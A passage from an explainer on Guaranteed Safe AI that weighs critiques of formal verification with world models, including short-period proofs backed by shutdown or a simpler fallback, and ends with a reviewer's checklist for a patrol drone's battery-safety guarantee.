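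The same approach is much harder for an AI system that deals with people. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the verifier check every behaviour in a set of possible human behaviours, to avoid having to predict exactly what people will do. This treats people as opponents who may choose anything in the set, so a large set may leave the AI system with nothing useful that it can safely do.

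They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, accurate enough world models must be possible. That does not follow. Guaranteeing a safe landing in gusty wind requires a list of everything the wind might do, but a skilled pilot who could not give that list can still land by correcting errors as they occur.

They reply more convincingly that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world. A world model makes those assumptions explicit, so a reviewer can notice that the patrol drone's list of outcomes leaves out gusts. Testing assumes that real use will resemble the test, which is harder to examine.

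Another objection is that proofs will cover only short periods. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that short periods can be enough if the system shuts down or hands over to a simpler backup whenever the verifier has not approved the next period. The verifier then only has to show that the backup could still restore safety. Minimal levels provide this guarantee for the patrol drone, which makes an attempt only if it could still return to the charger after a failure. It is less clear what backup could work for an AI system whose actions are hard to undo, such as one that has already published dangerous information.

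*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a complete guarantee under stated assumptions. It says that the methods of the time could not give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems would behave, but that further work might. The co-author's reply to the critics likewise claims only that the approach deserves serious investment.

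Supporters of the proposal expect AI to help write both the proofs and the models. AI systems have since solved major open problems in mathematics, including the linear programming problem mentioned earlier, so the proofs may well become the easier part. Critics mainly object that the models may not match the world, which better proofs would not fix.

### A reviewer's checklist

1. Which vehicle, starting places, charge levels and period does the guarantee cover?
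2. Who listed the possible outcomes of each action, on what evidence, and what did they leave out?
3. Does every simplification in the model err on the safe side?
4. Do the costs cover the worst weather in which the vehicle may operate, and what keeps it on the ground in anything worse?
5. Has someone other than the developer checked the exact table that will run on the vehicle, from every permitted starting level?
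6. How far can the charge reading be wrong when the battery is cold, old or nearly empty, and does the vehicle allow for that?
7. Do tests on the real hardware show that the vehicle takes the right action in time, even after a restart that may have erased its counter?
8. What was the capacity at the last measurement, and at what value must the operator recompute the strategy or end the mission?
9. What does the vehicle do if a charger is occupied or broken, or if its charge falls below the minimal level?
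10. How likely is the vehicle to reach its target within the time that matters to the operator?
11. What do the remaining risks add up to over the whole mission, and which of the figures are guesses?
12. Who has assessed collisions, faults, attacks and the purpose of the mission?
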